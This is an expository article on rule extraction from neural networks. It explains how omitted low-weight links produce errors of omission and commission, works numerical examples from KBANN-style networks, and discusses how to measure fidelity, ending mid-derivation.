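# Fidelity of rules extracted from neural networks: how omitted low-weight links cause errors of omission and commission

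## Networks, extracted rules and the two ways they can disagree

A neural network is a program that computes its answers from a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the answers fit a collection of examples. The weights hold everything the network has learned, but a person can understand very little by reading them. Rule extraction tries to turn a trained network into statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then the answer is yes". Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 132 extraction methods in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*. They define extraction as any algorithm that produces, from a trained predictor, symbolic knowledge that reflects the predictor's behaviour with high fidelity. Fidelity means agreement with the network, whether or not the network is right.

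Rule extraction is older than the current interest in explaining AI systems. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and found many papers in the 1990s, then a decline, then a recent revival. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that if a network cannot explain its decisions, people can hardly trust it on a real problem or apply what it has learned to a related one. Ciatto and colleagues point out that extracted rules also let a person look for kinds of input that the network gets wrong, or gets right for reasons nobody would defend. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, considers driving and power grids, where certification is a concern and it matters a great deal whether the rules are true of the network.

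### Reading a unit as a rule

A network consists of units, and links connect them. Each link into a unit has a weight, positive if the input counts in favour and negative if it counts against. The unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold, which the older papers call the bias. In symbols, unit $i$ computes

$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j - \theta_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s \cdot net_i}}$$

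where $a_j$ is the signal from unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ the weight on the link, $\theta_i$ the threshold and $s$ a number that sets how steep the curve is. A sum well above the threshold gives an output near 1 (the unit is on), and a sum well below it gives an output near 0.

A simple burglar alarm could consist of a single unit with three links and a threshold of 6. The links are "the door is open" with weight 4, "something moves in the hall" with weight 4, and "someone has entered the owner's code" with weight −4. An open door and movement together add up to 8, so the alarm sounds. If someone has also entered the code, the sum is only 4 and the alarm stays silent. An open door alone also gives 4, which is too little. Only one of the eight possible combinations of inputs exceeds the threshold, so a single rule describes the unit completely: if the door is open and something moves in the hall and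 nobody has entered the code, then the alarm sounds. Each condition in the if-part is an antecedent, and a rule that requires all its antecedents is a conjunctive rule.

This reading assumes that every signal is either 0 or 1, which is often true of inputs but is an approximation for hidden units, the ones between input and output. The alarm unit, for example, clears its threshold by 2, and with $s = 1$ its output is 0.88. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, do not consider the assumption very restrictive, because a small change to the curve makes it behave almost like a step. With $s = 5$, the same unit's output is 0.99995. If every signal is 0 or 1, each link carries either its full weight or nothing. Extracting rules then means searching, at each unit, for sets of incoming links that guarantee a sum above the threshold whatever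 the remaining links carry.

If the alarm's threshold is lowered from 6 to 2 and the weights stay the same, an open door or movement is enough to sound it when nobody has entered the code, and the two together are enough even when someone has. Three conjunctive rules would cover these cases, but a single rule is clearer: sound the alarm if at least 2 of {door open, movement, no code} are true. This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N antecedents are true. It is an ordinary conjunctive rule when M equals N and a list of alternatives when M equals 1, so M-of-N rules can express anything that conjunctive rules can. They can also be much more compact. *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, by Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, includes a rule from biologists' knowledge that requires 6 of 10 neighbouring positions in a DNA sequence to hold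 one of two letters. Expressing it with conjunctive rules over those ten conditions would take 210 rules.

Real units rarely have such tidy weights. A worked example from the 1991 paper by Towell and Shavlik has a threshold of 10.9 and seven links, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. Any two of the heavy links total 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, but one heavy link and all four light ones total only 10.5. The rule "2 of {A, C, F}", where A, C and F are the inputs on the heavy links, therefore describes the unit exactly, and the four light links can be omitted without error. These are low-weight links, meaning that their weights are small compared with the largest weights into the same unit. The total of 10.5 is only 0.4 below the threshold, so a fifth light link would raise it above the threshold and the rule would no longer be exact.

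### Where the light links came from

The networks that Towell and Shavlik studied contained low-weight links by design. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes their system, KBANN, in full. KBANN starts from a "domain theory", a set of hand-written rules that roughly characterise a category. It translates the rules into a network, trains the network on examples to correct the rules, and can then extract the corrected rules as an optional last step.

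To translate a conjunctive rule, KBANN creates a unit with a link of weight $\omega$ for each positive antecedent and a link of weight $-\omega$ for each negated one. It sets the threshold at $(P - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\omega$, where $P$ is the number of positive antecedents. The weighted sum of the inputs can then exceed the threshold only when all the positive antecedents are true and none of the negated ones is. Towell and Shavlik usually set $\omega$ to 4, a value they found by trial. For a rule with two positive antecedents and one negated one, this gives the weights and threshold of the burglar alarm above.

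Suppose two rules conclude Y, one from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together and the other from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven conditions fed one unit with equal weights, a threshold low enough for 1, 2 and 3 to activate it would also let 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it, though they satisfy neither rule. When several rules share a conclusion, KBANN therefore gives each rule its own unit and connects these units to another with a threshold of $\omega/2$, which any one of them can activate.

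At this stage the network gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN then adds input units for features that an expert considers relevant but the rules never mention, and hidden units if the user asks for them. It puts links of weight zero between all units in neighbouring layers that the rules did not already connect. Finally, it shifts every weight and threshold by a random amount too small to affect the network's computations before training. The network now has heavy links that encode the rules (Noordewier and colleagues used weights of 3 and −3 in their earlier version) and light links that KBANN added. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce errors on examples, can then strengthen a link that the experts overlooked and weaken one that they got wrong.

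One of the tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The original rules came from the biological literature and needed correcting. They required exact matches at many positions and, before training, classified none of the 106 examples as promoters, although 53 were. The network built from them had 228 input units, four for each of 57 positions in the sequence. The trained network from which Towell and Shavlik extracted rules had 3,000 links, most of which had been added and corresponded to nothing in the original rules.

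The extracted rules accepted imperfect matches, whereas the original ones had required every letter to match. They also dropped the group of rules about the twist of the DNA helix, as did another rule-correcting system that involved no neural network. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the letters outside two binding regions matter less than the biological hypothesis had suggested. This is about the strongest case for using rule extraction to pass on knowledge, because a biologist could dispute a finding stated as rules but not one held in 3,000 weights. It also assumes that training does not much change what each unit stands for. Otherwise, the labels that the extracted rules inherit from the original ones would be misleading. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they examined, but noted that earlier work cast doubt on whether this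 holds generally.

### Two families of methods

Towell and Shavlik's method writes a rule for each hidden and output unit from the weights of its links, then chains the rules together. This is unit-by-unit extraction ("decompositional" in the literature). Black-box extraction ("pedagogical" in the literature) ignores the weights and learns rules from pairs of inputs and outputs, so it would work on any system that produces outputs from inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list "eclectic" methods, which examine the units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

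Nearly half of the methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed are black-box methods, which work, in principle, on any predictor trained on labelled examples, while a unit-by-unit method works only on the sort of model it was made for. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which presents a way of compiling networks for small devices, still sorts earlier work into these two groups. Its example of a black-box method is TREPAN, which queries the network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. Its unit-by-unit examples are DeepRED, which derives intermediate rules layer by layer in deep networks, and ECLAIRE, which scales better. Unit-by-unit methods scale poorly. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), even the more efficient layer-by-layer searches typically handle only very small networks, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of input attributes.

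Unit-by-unit and black-box methods lose small influences in different ways. A unit-by-unit method examines the network's links and discards the low-weight ones, so a user can identify the discarded links and their weights. A black-box method doesn't examine the links. If its tree tests six features and the network responds weakly to sixty, the rules omit the other fifty-four, and the procedure keeps no record of how much those features affected the network's output.

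### Omission and commission

Suppose that, after KBANN-style training, the burglar alarm (with its threshold back at 6) has a dozen light links besides the three heavy ones. A window ajar, a late hour and a car idling outside each count slightly towards an alarm. A family phone on the home network and a recently boiled kettle each count slightly against it. Someone uses only the heavy links to write the rule that the alarm sounds if the door is open, there is movement and no code has been entered.

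Suppose a rule extracted from an alarm network calls for an alarm when the door is open and something is moving, and omits signals with small weights. An error of omission occurs when the network accepts an input that the rules reject. For example, something moves in the hall while the door is shut, so the rule does not call for an alarm. But the window is ajar, it is three in the morning and there is a car outside, and the small weights of these signals together lift the network's sum over the threshold, so the alarm sounds. An error of commission occurs when the rules accept an input that the network rejects. For example, a daughter comes home and forgets the code. The door is open and she is moving, so the rule calls for an alarm, but small signals such as the phone and the kettle pull the sum below the threshold, and the alarm stays silent.

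Both definitions use the network as the standard. If it had been a burglar on Saturday, carrying a stolen phone, the rule would have been right and the network wrong, but the disagreement would still count as an error of commission. An input that satisfies no rule counts as rejected. When there are more than two categories, the definitions apply to each one separately, so a single wrong label can be an error of omission for one category and an error of commission for another.

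Which error is worse depends on how the rules are used. Omissions matter most to an inspector who reads the rules to find out what a network will accept, because they are accepted cases that no rule covers. Someone who wants to rely on a rule whenever it applies has more reason to worry about commissions. Wurm's ideal set of rules has neither error, since its predictions always match the network's output and every input falls under at least one rule. He also wants the set to be small and to come from an efficient algorithm.

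In 1993 Towell and Shavlik wrote that the only way to limit the kinds of differences between extracted rules and a reasonably complex network is to copy a unit and its links exactly. Errors of both omission and commission may occur, generally because of the cumulative effect of low-weight links that the rules leave out. Towell and Shavlik considered keeping such errors few "without simply rewriting the network as a set of rules" one of the chief problems of rule extraction. A complete rewriting would have perfect fidelity but be as hard to read as the weights.

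The first part of this is slightly overstated. At a single unit with all-or-nothing inputs, a rule cannot produce an error of commission if its antecedents guarantee a sum above the threshold whatever the other links do. The search described earlier looks for such rules, but they miss many of the cases that the unit accepts unless there are a great many of them. Towell and Shavlik present the role of low-weight links as a general observation, and the agreement figures in their paper do not separate omissions from commissions or trace either to particular links. Their tests on artificial problems provide some indirect support. Networks that had fitted every training example still misclassified new ones, while the extracted rules classified all the new examples correctly. Towell and Shavlik attributed the networks' errors to chance correlations among low-weight links. If they were right, the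 links that the rules left out did change the networks' answers, although in this case the answers were better without them.

More than thirty years later, *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) makes the stronger claim that any method that trains a network first and approximates it with rules afterwards introduces an "irreducible fidelity gap". It proposes a kind of network that can be read exactly as a logical formula once its units meet certain conditions. "Irreducible" seems too strong for networks with all-or-nothing units. Towell and Shavlik observed in 1991 that an exhaustive search through the links of every unit would, in the limit, yield rules that reproduce the network's behaviour, though they called that search impossible to carry out because there are too many combinations.

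## How small weights left out of a rule add up to errors

A rule can leave out a link without error as long as the link would not have changed the unit's output. That depends on how far above or below the threshold the sum of the other links is.

### The margin and the omitted sum

Take one unit and one input. Let $K$ be the total on the links that the rule keeps, $O$ the total on the links that it omits, and $\theta$ the threshold. The unit switches on when $K + O > \theta$. A rule that describes the kept links exactly holds when $K > \theta$. The unit and the rule can therefore disagree in only two ways:

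$$\text{omission: } K \le \theta < K + O \qquad\qquad \text{commission: } K + O \le \theta < K$$

The kept links leave a margin equal to the distance between $K$ and $\theta$. The rule errs when the combined effect of the omitted links is large enough to cross that margin. As with the burglar alarm's light links, leaving out supporting links causes errors of omission, and leaving out opposing links causes errors of commission.

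When inputs are 0 or 1, each link contributes either its full weight or nothing, so the signs of the omitted weights are enough to tell which errors are possible, without running any tests. A rule can make only errors of omission if all the omitted weights are positive, and only errors of commission if they are all negative.

The seven-link unit from 1991 had a threshold of 10.9, three links with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1, and the rule "2 of the 3 large" described it exactly. Suppose the unit gains one more link of weight 1.1 and three of weight −1.1, but the rule stays the same. The unit now has eleven inputs, with $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible combinations. If $p$ of the five inputs with small positive weights and $q$ of the three with negative weights are on, the rule leaves out a total contribution of $1.1\,(p - q)$, which ranges from −3.3 to 5.5 in steps of 1.1.

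With two large links on, the kept total is 12.2 and the margin is 1.3. Each surplus opposing input subtracts 1.1, so it takes a surplus of two to switch the unit off. The network therefore rejects the input when $q$ exceeds $p$ by at least 2. This happens with two opposing inputs and no supporting one (3 combinations), three opposing and none supporting (1), and three opposing and one supporting (5), for a total of 9 of the 256 combinations of light inputs. There are three ways to choose the two large links, so there are 27 errors of commission.

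With one large link on, the kept total is 6.1, which is 4.8 short of the threshold. The light inputs can make up the difference only if all five supporting inputs are on, adding 5.5, and no opposing input is on. Four supporting inputs add only 4.4. This single combination of light inputs can occur with any of the three large links, so there are 3 errors of omission. With all three large links on, or none, the total is too far from the threshold for the light links to change the result.

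| Large links on | Ways to choose them | Kept total | Rule | Light combinations (of 256) that reverse the answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 18.3 | accepts | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 12.2 | accepts | 9 | 27 commissions |
| 1 | 3 | 6.1 | rejects | 1 | 3 omissions |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | rejects | 0 | 0 |

The rule accepts four of the eight combinations of large links, hence $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ inputs. The network rejects 27 of these and accepts 3 that the rule rejects, so it accepts $1{,}024 - 27 + 3 = 1{,}000$. The rule and the network agree on 2,018 of the 2,048 inputs, a fidelity of 98.5%. The rule is never wrong when all three large links are on, but it is wrong on 3.5% of the inputs with exactly two on, although its wording treats both cases alike.

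Links that are negligible individually can matter together. When Towell and Shavlik counted the antecedents implicit in a trained network, they ignored links lighter than a hundredth of the unit's threshold, reasoning that such weights have little effect. But in their promoter network, 57 inputs are on for any DNA sequence, one for each position. If the links from those inputs all had positive weights just under that limit, together they would supply more than half of the input the unit needs to switch on.

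### Worst case and typical case

In the worst case, the links a rule omits have a combined effect equal to the sum of their weights' sizes, $\sum |w_j|$. Fifty-seven light links rarely all act in the same direction, though, so the combined effect is usually smaller. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical effect is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, $\sqrt{\sum w_j^2}$, because most of the individual effects cancel. With four times as many links of equal weight, the worst case is four times as large, but the typical case doubles.

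Some networks code an absent feature as −1 instead of 0, so every link always contributes to the total. Suppose such a unit has a threshold of 0, one link of weight 1 and 401 links of weight 0.05, and the rule keeps only the heavy link. That link alone always puts the unit 1 above or 1 below its threshold. The omitted links can add up to as much as 20.05, but if features are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, the standard deviation of their total is $\sqrt{401 \times 0.05^2}$, or almost exactly 1. The rule errs when this total opposes the heavy link by more than 1, which happens on about 16% of inputs. Half of these errors are omissions and half are commissions.

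The error rate falls quickly as the margin widens. Servedio's *Every Linear Threshold Function Has a Low-Weight Approximator* uses the standard Hoeffding bound. For independent inputs of +1 or −1, the chance that the omitted total reaches $\gamma$ times its typical size in a given direction is at most $e^{-\gamma^2/2}$. If the heavy link had weight 4 instead of 1, the error rate would be at most about 0.03%. Ruling out errors altogether would take a weight above 20.05. At a margin of 1, the bound is 61% but the true error rate is 16%, so the bound is informative only when the margin is several times the typical omitted total.

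With inputs of 0 or 1, the omitted links also have a nonzero average effect. In the eleven-link unit, if every input is on half the time, the light links add 1.1 on average and vary around that by about 1.6. A rule could allow for the average by changing its threshold, and Towell and Shavlik's method does retrain the thresholds after it drops links. The correction would make no difference in this unit, because the kept links can only total 0, 6.1, 12.2 or 18.3, so any threshold from 6.1 up to just under 12.2 gives the same rule.

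Servedio's proof also shows that the heavy weights matter as much as the light ones. He picks a distance $\eta$ and notes that a shortened unit can differ from the original only if the omitted total is at least $\eta$ in size or the kept total lies within $\eta$ of the threshold. He then bounds the chance of each. Omission causes few errors when the weights shrink fast. For example, a unit that compares two binary numbers gives each digit half the weight of the one before it. A rule that uses only the first seven digits of each number can err only when those digits are the same in both, which happens for one random pair in 128.

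Weights that fall quickly at first and then level off into a long tail of similar values are harder. Servedio writes that it does not seem possible simply to cut off the tail in this case, and he rounds the light weights to coarser values so that they still count. The unit with 401 light links is a small example of this shape. A knowledge-based network, with a few heavy links from the original rules and hundreds of light ones that KBANN added, could easily have it too, though training decides how light the added links remain. (How many links a rule must keep for a given error rate is a question for the choice of rule-set size.)

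Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran into the gap between the two cases when they tried to prove how accurate small networks were. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four numbers. One pattern, about 620 times as large as the next, mostly determined which number these networks attended to. The remaining terms looked like noise. Removing those that depended on a number's position raised the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

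A proof, however, cannot assume that leftovers cancel, so it must allow for the values that would do the most harm. A long proof that checked many cases one by one guaranteed 95% accuracy, and a shorter one that relied more on the simplified description guaranteed about 63%. With a cruder bound on the leftovers, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%, although the networks are right more than 99.9% of the time. A worst-case bound over many omitted links may therefore be almost useless for estimating how often extracted rules are wrong, but it is still the right quantity for someone who needs a guarantee or expects an opponent to choose the inputs.

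The typical case depends on independence, and real inputs are seldom independent. In the burglar alarm, a family phone on the home network and a recently boiled kettle both mean that someone is at home, so they count against the alarm on the same evenings. For inputs of +1 or −1 that are on half the time, the variance of the omitted total is

$$\sum_j w_j^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} w_j w_k \rho_{jk}$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between inputs $j$ and $k$. The second sum runs over pairs, and 401 links form 80,200 pairs. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, which few people would notice in a data set, the typical omitted total rises from 1.0 to 2.2 and the rule errs on about a third of inputs instead of 16%. If all the light inputs move together, they outweigh the heavy link every time, and the rule is wrong on half of all inputs, which is no better than tossing a coin.

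Correlation between inputs can also make errors less likely. Two correlated inputs whose weights have opposite signs cancel more reliably than independent ones. Low-weight inputs that tend to agree with the high-weight one push towards the answer that the rule already gives. The coding of the DNA problem also limits the worst case. Each position holds only one of four letters, so at most one of its four links can contribute, and a bound that adds up all four overstates the possible error. In general, though, an estimate that multiplies probabilities as if the inputs were independent is likely to be too optimistic. It is safer to compute the total contribution of the omitted links on real inputs and count how often it crosses the margin.

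### From one unit to the whole network

An error in a hidden unit passes to the units it feeds. If signals are on or off, an omitted total that crosses the margin by 0.01 flips the hidden unit as completely as one that crosses it by 5. The next unit then receives an error equal to the full weight of the link between them, so omitting a few low-weight links can cause a large error there. If that link is negative, an error of omission can also become an error of commission. The rules wrongly leave the hidden unit off, which removes its negative input to the next unit, and they may then accept something that the network rejects.

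The next unit can also give the right output despite the error. In the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted for promoters, a sequence must pass at two binding regions, and any one of four rules is enough to pass at each. If one rule for the first region wrongly fails but another holds, the region still passes. With KBANN's initial weight of 4 for each rule and a threshold of 2, the total falls from 8 to 4, so the unit stays on. If the second region fails, the sequence is rejected with or without the error. The error changes the output only when the first region depends on that one rule and the second region passes.

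When units are either on or off, the chained rules must agree with the network on any input where every unit's rule agrees with its unit. The share of inputs on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of the rules' individual error rates, measured on the signals that occur in the network. If the rules for ten hidden units are each wrong about 1.5% of the time, like the rule for the eleven-link unit, and the output unit's rule is exact, the chained rules and the network can disagree on at most 15% of inputs. The actual figure is usually lower because later units absorb some of the errors.

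When signals are graded, the size of an error carries forward, and each layer rescales it. This has been studied more closely in research on pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, than in research on rule extraction. Deleting a weight is the same operation as leaving a link out of a rule. *EfficientXpert* (2025), which presents a pruning method for language models, gives an example in which two inputs, 3 and 6, feed two hidden units, and these feed two outputs. Deleting a weight of 2 on the input of 3 lowers the first hidden unit by 6, and deleting a weight of 1 on the input of 6 lowers the second by 6. Each deletion therefore causes the same squared error at the hidden layer, 36.

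The first hidden unit's outgoing weights are 4 and 4, so its error lowers the two outputs by 24 each, for a total squared error of 1,152. The second hidden unit's outgoing weights are 8 and 1, so its error lowers them by 48 and 6, for a total squared error of 2,340. Deleting the lighter of the two links therefore caused about twice as much squared error, but a method that ranks links only by weight would have deleted it first.

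Such errors could accumulate or shrink as they pass through many layers. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) argues that they accumulate from the first layer to the last, in a "reconstruction error explosion", and recommends deleting fewer weights in the early layers. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a single error by adding random noise to the output of one layer of the language model LLaMA-2-7B and tracking its effect through the later layers.

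Jing and colleagues found that noise of 1% of the signal, about as much as pruning causes, mostly grew if it started in an early layer and shrank if it started in a middle or late one. Noise a hundred times smaller grew from every starting layer they tried. They think the most likely reason is that small disturbances pass through the network almost linearly, while larger ones engage parts, such as normalisation, that pull the signal back towards its usual course. They accept that total error grows with depth when every layer has lost weights, because what remains of each layer's error adds up. Their results suggest that omissions in early layers need the most caution. The results also show how different graded networks are from the units of the 1990s, in which the smallest errors disappear unless a sum is close to its threshold.

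### Errors that have other causes

Even a rule that keeps every link can disagree with the network. Towell and Shavlik's method replaces the weights of similar links with their group's average, which slightly changes the sum. *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991) shows a unit with a threshold of 10, three links with weights of 6.0, 6.0 and 6.2, and four with weights of 3.1, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.5. The diagram omits the unit's light links. The extracted rule gives each of the three heavier links a weight of 6.1 and each of the other four a weight of 3.2.

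If only the inputs with weights 3.3, 3.3 and 3.5 are on, the unit's sum is 10.1 and it switches on. With the averaged weight of 3.2, the rule's sum is only $3 \times 3.2 = 9.6$, so the rule does not hold. This is an error of omission even though no link is missing. It is the only disagreement among the 128 combinations of these seven inputs, so averaging causes little error here, but it would cause more if many sums lay near the threshold.

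Treating graded signals as on or off is another source of error. A unit that clears its threshold by 2 has an output of 0.88, which the rule counts as 1. If two such units feed the large links of the 1991 unit, and its low-weight inputs are off, the total under the rule is 12.2, so the rule predicts that the unit will switch on. The actual total is about 10.7, just under the threshold of 10.9. This is an error of commission, even though the omitted links contribute nothing to the total. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik said they retrained the thresholds during extraction to compensate for units not being quite all-or-nothing.

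The severity of the problem depends on where the hidden units come from. Towell and colleagues found that units built from the original rules almost always ended training with outputs close to 0 or 1. Hidden units added with random starting weights did so less reliably, and the researchers sometimes had to steepen these units' activation curves during training to push the outputs apart. Alexander and Mozer point out in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* that intermediate outputs also occur when even the weights a rule keeps are small, because the unit then operates in the middle of its curve. Their method reports the size of the kept weights, which can serve as a warning.

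A search that stops early causes errors too. Towell and Shavlik compared their method with one they called SUBSET, which looks for sets of supporting links that together exceed a unit's threshold. For each set, it then looks for groups of opposing links that would cancel it. They capped both searches to keep the number of rules manageable. Missing a supporting set leaves out a rule and causes an error of omission, while missing a group of opposing links leaves out an exception to a rule and causes an error of commission.

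A separate problem is that a unit's meaning can shift, which makes its label in the extracted rules misleading. Fidelity scores do not measure these shifts, because they can occur without changing any answer. Towell and Shavlik noted that they often happen when the original rules lack a term that the task requires, since the network then adapts an existing unit to represent it. They thought that an extraction system should at least flag the affected rules for review.

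### How well the evidence supports the 1993 claim

Towell and Shavlik claim that omitted links are the usual cause of errors. For a single unit with on-or-off inputs, this must be true if the rule is exact on the links it keeps, because nothing else could make the rule and the unit disagree. Whole extraction methods also average weights, round off signals and cut searches short, so for them the claim is empirical. The 1993 paper does not test it by removing one cause at a time.

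The paper's fidelity figures are some evidence that discarding light links isn't the most damaging simplification, since the method that does so deliberately agreed with the network more often than the capped SUBSET search did. One task was to find splice junctions, the points in a gene's DNA that mark where the cell will cut superfluous stretches out of the gene's RNA copy. On this task, the method that discards light links agreed with the network on 93% of training examples, and SUBSET on 86%. On promoters, the figures were 99% and 87%. The 99% can't be quite right, since the same table gives 98% agreement where the network was correct and only 10% where it was wrong.

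Other differences between the methods confound the comparison. Unlike SUBSET, Towell and Shavlik's method retrains the thresholds after it discards links, which repairs some of the damage. A capped search also tends to miss rules with many antecedents, which are the rules where light links would appear, so the cap may itself cause some light links to be left out. In Towell and Shavlik's method, one test for discarding a group of links was whether any training example needed it. Because the agreement figures in the table also come from training examples, they favor this method, and the discarded links could cause more errors on other inputs.

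Alexander and Mozer come closer to isolating the effect of simplified weights. They replaced each unit with the M-of-N rule whose weights were closest to the unit's own. A rule's weights are all equal for the links it keeps and zero for the rest. Their promoter network apparently had no hidden units, since one rule describes all of it: the sequence is a promoter if at least 5 of 13 listed letters are in place. The rule omits the other 215 inputs.

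The network classified every training example correctly and the rule classified 95.9% correctly, so the rule's fidelity on those examples is also 95.9%. On examples held back from training, the network was right 94.2% of the time and the rule 87.6%, so they must have disagreed on at least 6.6%. The network had no hidden units, so neither graded signals nor shifted meanings can explain the disagreement, and the search had no cap that could have made it miss a nearer rule. The disagreement must therefore come from the combination of dropping 215 links and making the other 13 equal. The experiment does not separate these two effects, and the rule nearest in weight is not necessarily the one that agrees with the network most often. It does show that simplifying weights can by itself lower fidelity by several percentage points.

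A direct test would change one thing at a time in the trained network. Setting only the low-weight links to zero and counting the changed answers shows how many errors of omission and how many of commission come from dropping those links. Averaging the weights in a fresh copy of the network, or forcing its hidden units to 0 or 1, shows how many errors each of those steps causes. These counts may not add up to the total, because one error can cancel another at the same unit. The test requires only the network and a set of inputs, so anyone extracting rules can run it on their own network instead of relying on a generalisation from 1993.

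## Measuring fidelity and deciding whether to want it

Anyone with a trained network and rules extracted from it can measure how well the two agree by running both on a chosen set of inputs and counting the results in a table with four cells.

| | Rules accept | Rules reject |
|---|---|---|
| Network accepts | $a$ | $b$ (errors of omission) |
| Network rejects | $c$ (errors of commission) | $d$ |

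Three figures follow from these counts:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{a+d}{a+b+c+d} \qquad \text{omission rate} = \frac{b}{a+b} \qquad \text{commission rate} = \frac{c}{a+c}$$

The omission rate is the share of the cases the network accepts that the rules miss, and the commission rate is the share of the cases the rules accept that the network rejects.

The rule for the eleven-link unit has a fidelity of 98.5%. The rule rejects 3 of the 1,000 inputs that the network accepts, an omission rate of 0.3%. The network rejects 27 of the 1,024 inputs that the rule accepts, a commission rate of 2.6%. Nearly all of the rule's errors are errors of commission, but the fidelity alone does not show this.

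### How a single number misleads

Suppose a network accepts only 100 of 10,000 inputs. An empty rule set, which rejects everything, agrees with the network on the other 9,900, so its fidelity is 99% although it misses every accepted case. A second rule set accepts the right 100 inputs and another 100 that the network rejects. Its fidelity is also 99%, but it misses nothing, and half of its acceptances are wrong. Another common way to state the commission rate is to divide these wrong acceptances by the number of inputs the network rejects. That would give about 1% and make the second rule set look almost perfect.

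Fidelity therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, the share of inputs that get the network's more common answer. Here the baseline is 99%, and neither rule set improves on it.

*Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020) reports fidelity both as plain agreement and as an F1 score, on training and test data. With the network's answers as the standard, F1 is $2a/(2a+b+c)$, which leaves out the inputs that both sides reject. The empty rule set scores 0 and the second one 67%. F1 improves on plain agreement but still mixes the two kinds of error. A third rule set that accepts 50 of the 100 inputs it should, and nothing else, also scores 67%, though it has the opposite fault of missing correct inputs rather than accepting wrong ones. Distinguishing it from the second set requires a separate rate for each kind of error.

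### Choosing the inputs

Every combination of eleven on-or-off inputs can easily be tested. A DNA sequence of 57 letters has $4^{57}$ (about $2 \times 10^{34}$) possibilities, so a test can cover only a tiny sample of them, although a proof can sometimes cover all inputs without running them. The choice of sample can completely change the measured fidelity, even for the same network and rules.

The 98.5% figure for the eleven-link unit weights every input combination equally. Suppose that in use each large input is on half the time, each of the three small opposing inputs 90% of the time, and each of the five small supporting inputs 10% of the time, all independently. When exactly two large inputs are on, the opposing inputs outnumber the supporting ones by two or more in 81% of cases, causing an error of commission each time. Exactly two large inputs are on in three cases out of eight, so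 fidelity falls to about 70%. The commission rate rises from 2.6% to 61%.

Someone who wants to know how often the rules and the network will disagree in use should therefore test them on inputs collected from use. Randomly generated inputs are better for finding out what the network does in situations the data don't include, but they can be very unrealistic. Random strings of DNA letters, for example, would probably contain few promoters, and if the network rejects nearly all of them, an empty rule set will agree with it almost every time.

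The inputs should also be held out, meaning that nobody used them to train the network or extract the rules. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) measured how much this matters. They trained networks on 25 public two-class data sets and fitted a decision tree to each network's answers. Each path through a tree to a leaf is one rule, and the share of training examples in the leaf for which the network gave the same answer as the rule estimates that rule's fidelity. On average, these estimates were six percentage points higher than the agreement on held-out examples. On a data set of 208 sonar echoes, the estimates averaged about 91%, but the true fidelity was 71.5%.

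Fidelity on training records and on held-out records can be nearly the same when there are plenty of examples. Fuller and Wilson (2005), in *Comparing Methods to Extract the Knowledge from Neural Networks*, tested two extraction methods on 30,000 records from a fictitious bank, each with only five input variables. For both methods, average fidelity on the two sets of records differed by less than 0.2 points. They also complain that earlier studies of one of the methods did not make clear whether their results came from training data, test data or both, so readers cannot judge those results.

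The omission rate is measured only on inputs that the network accepts, and these may be few. If a rule set makes no errors of omission on 53 accepted inputs (the number of promoters among the 106 DNA examples), the true rate could still be as high as 5.5% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 1% would require about 300 accepted inputs without an error.

### Why similar accuracy is not enough

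If the rules and the network agree on most inputs, their accuracies must be close, because only inputs on which they disagree can make their accuracies differ. But two classifiers with the same accuracy can still disagree often. If each is right 90% of the time and they make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of all inputs.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, nevertheless define fidelity as a percentage that compares the accuracy of the extracted rules with the network's. Their system extracts the rules layer by layer, as a logic program. Their first task has 1,000 examples, each a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is yes if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1 and no otherwise. In the configuration with the most accurate network, the network was right on 96.3% of test examples and the rules on 94%, averaged over five splits of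 the data, which gives a ratio of 97.6%.

With two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If $e_N$ is the network's error rate and $e_R$ that of the rules, then, as long as the two add up to no more than 1,

$$|e_N - e_R| \;\le\; \text{disagreement} \;\le\; e_N + e_R$$

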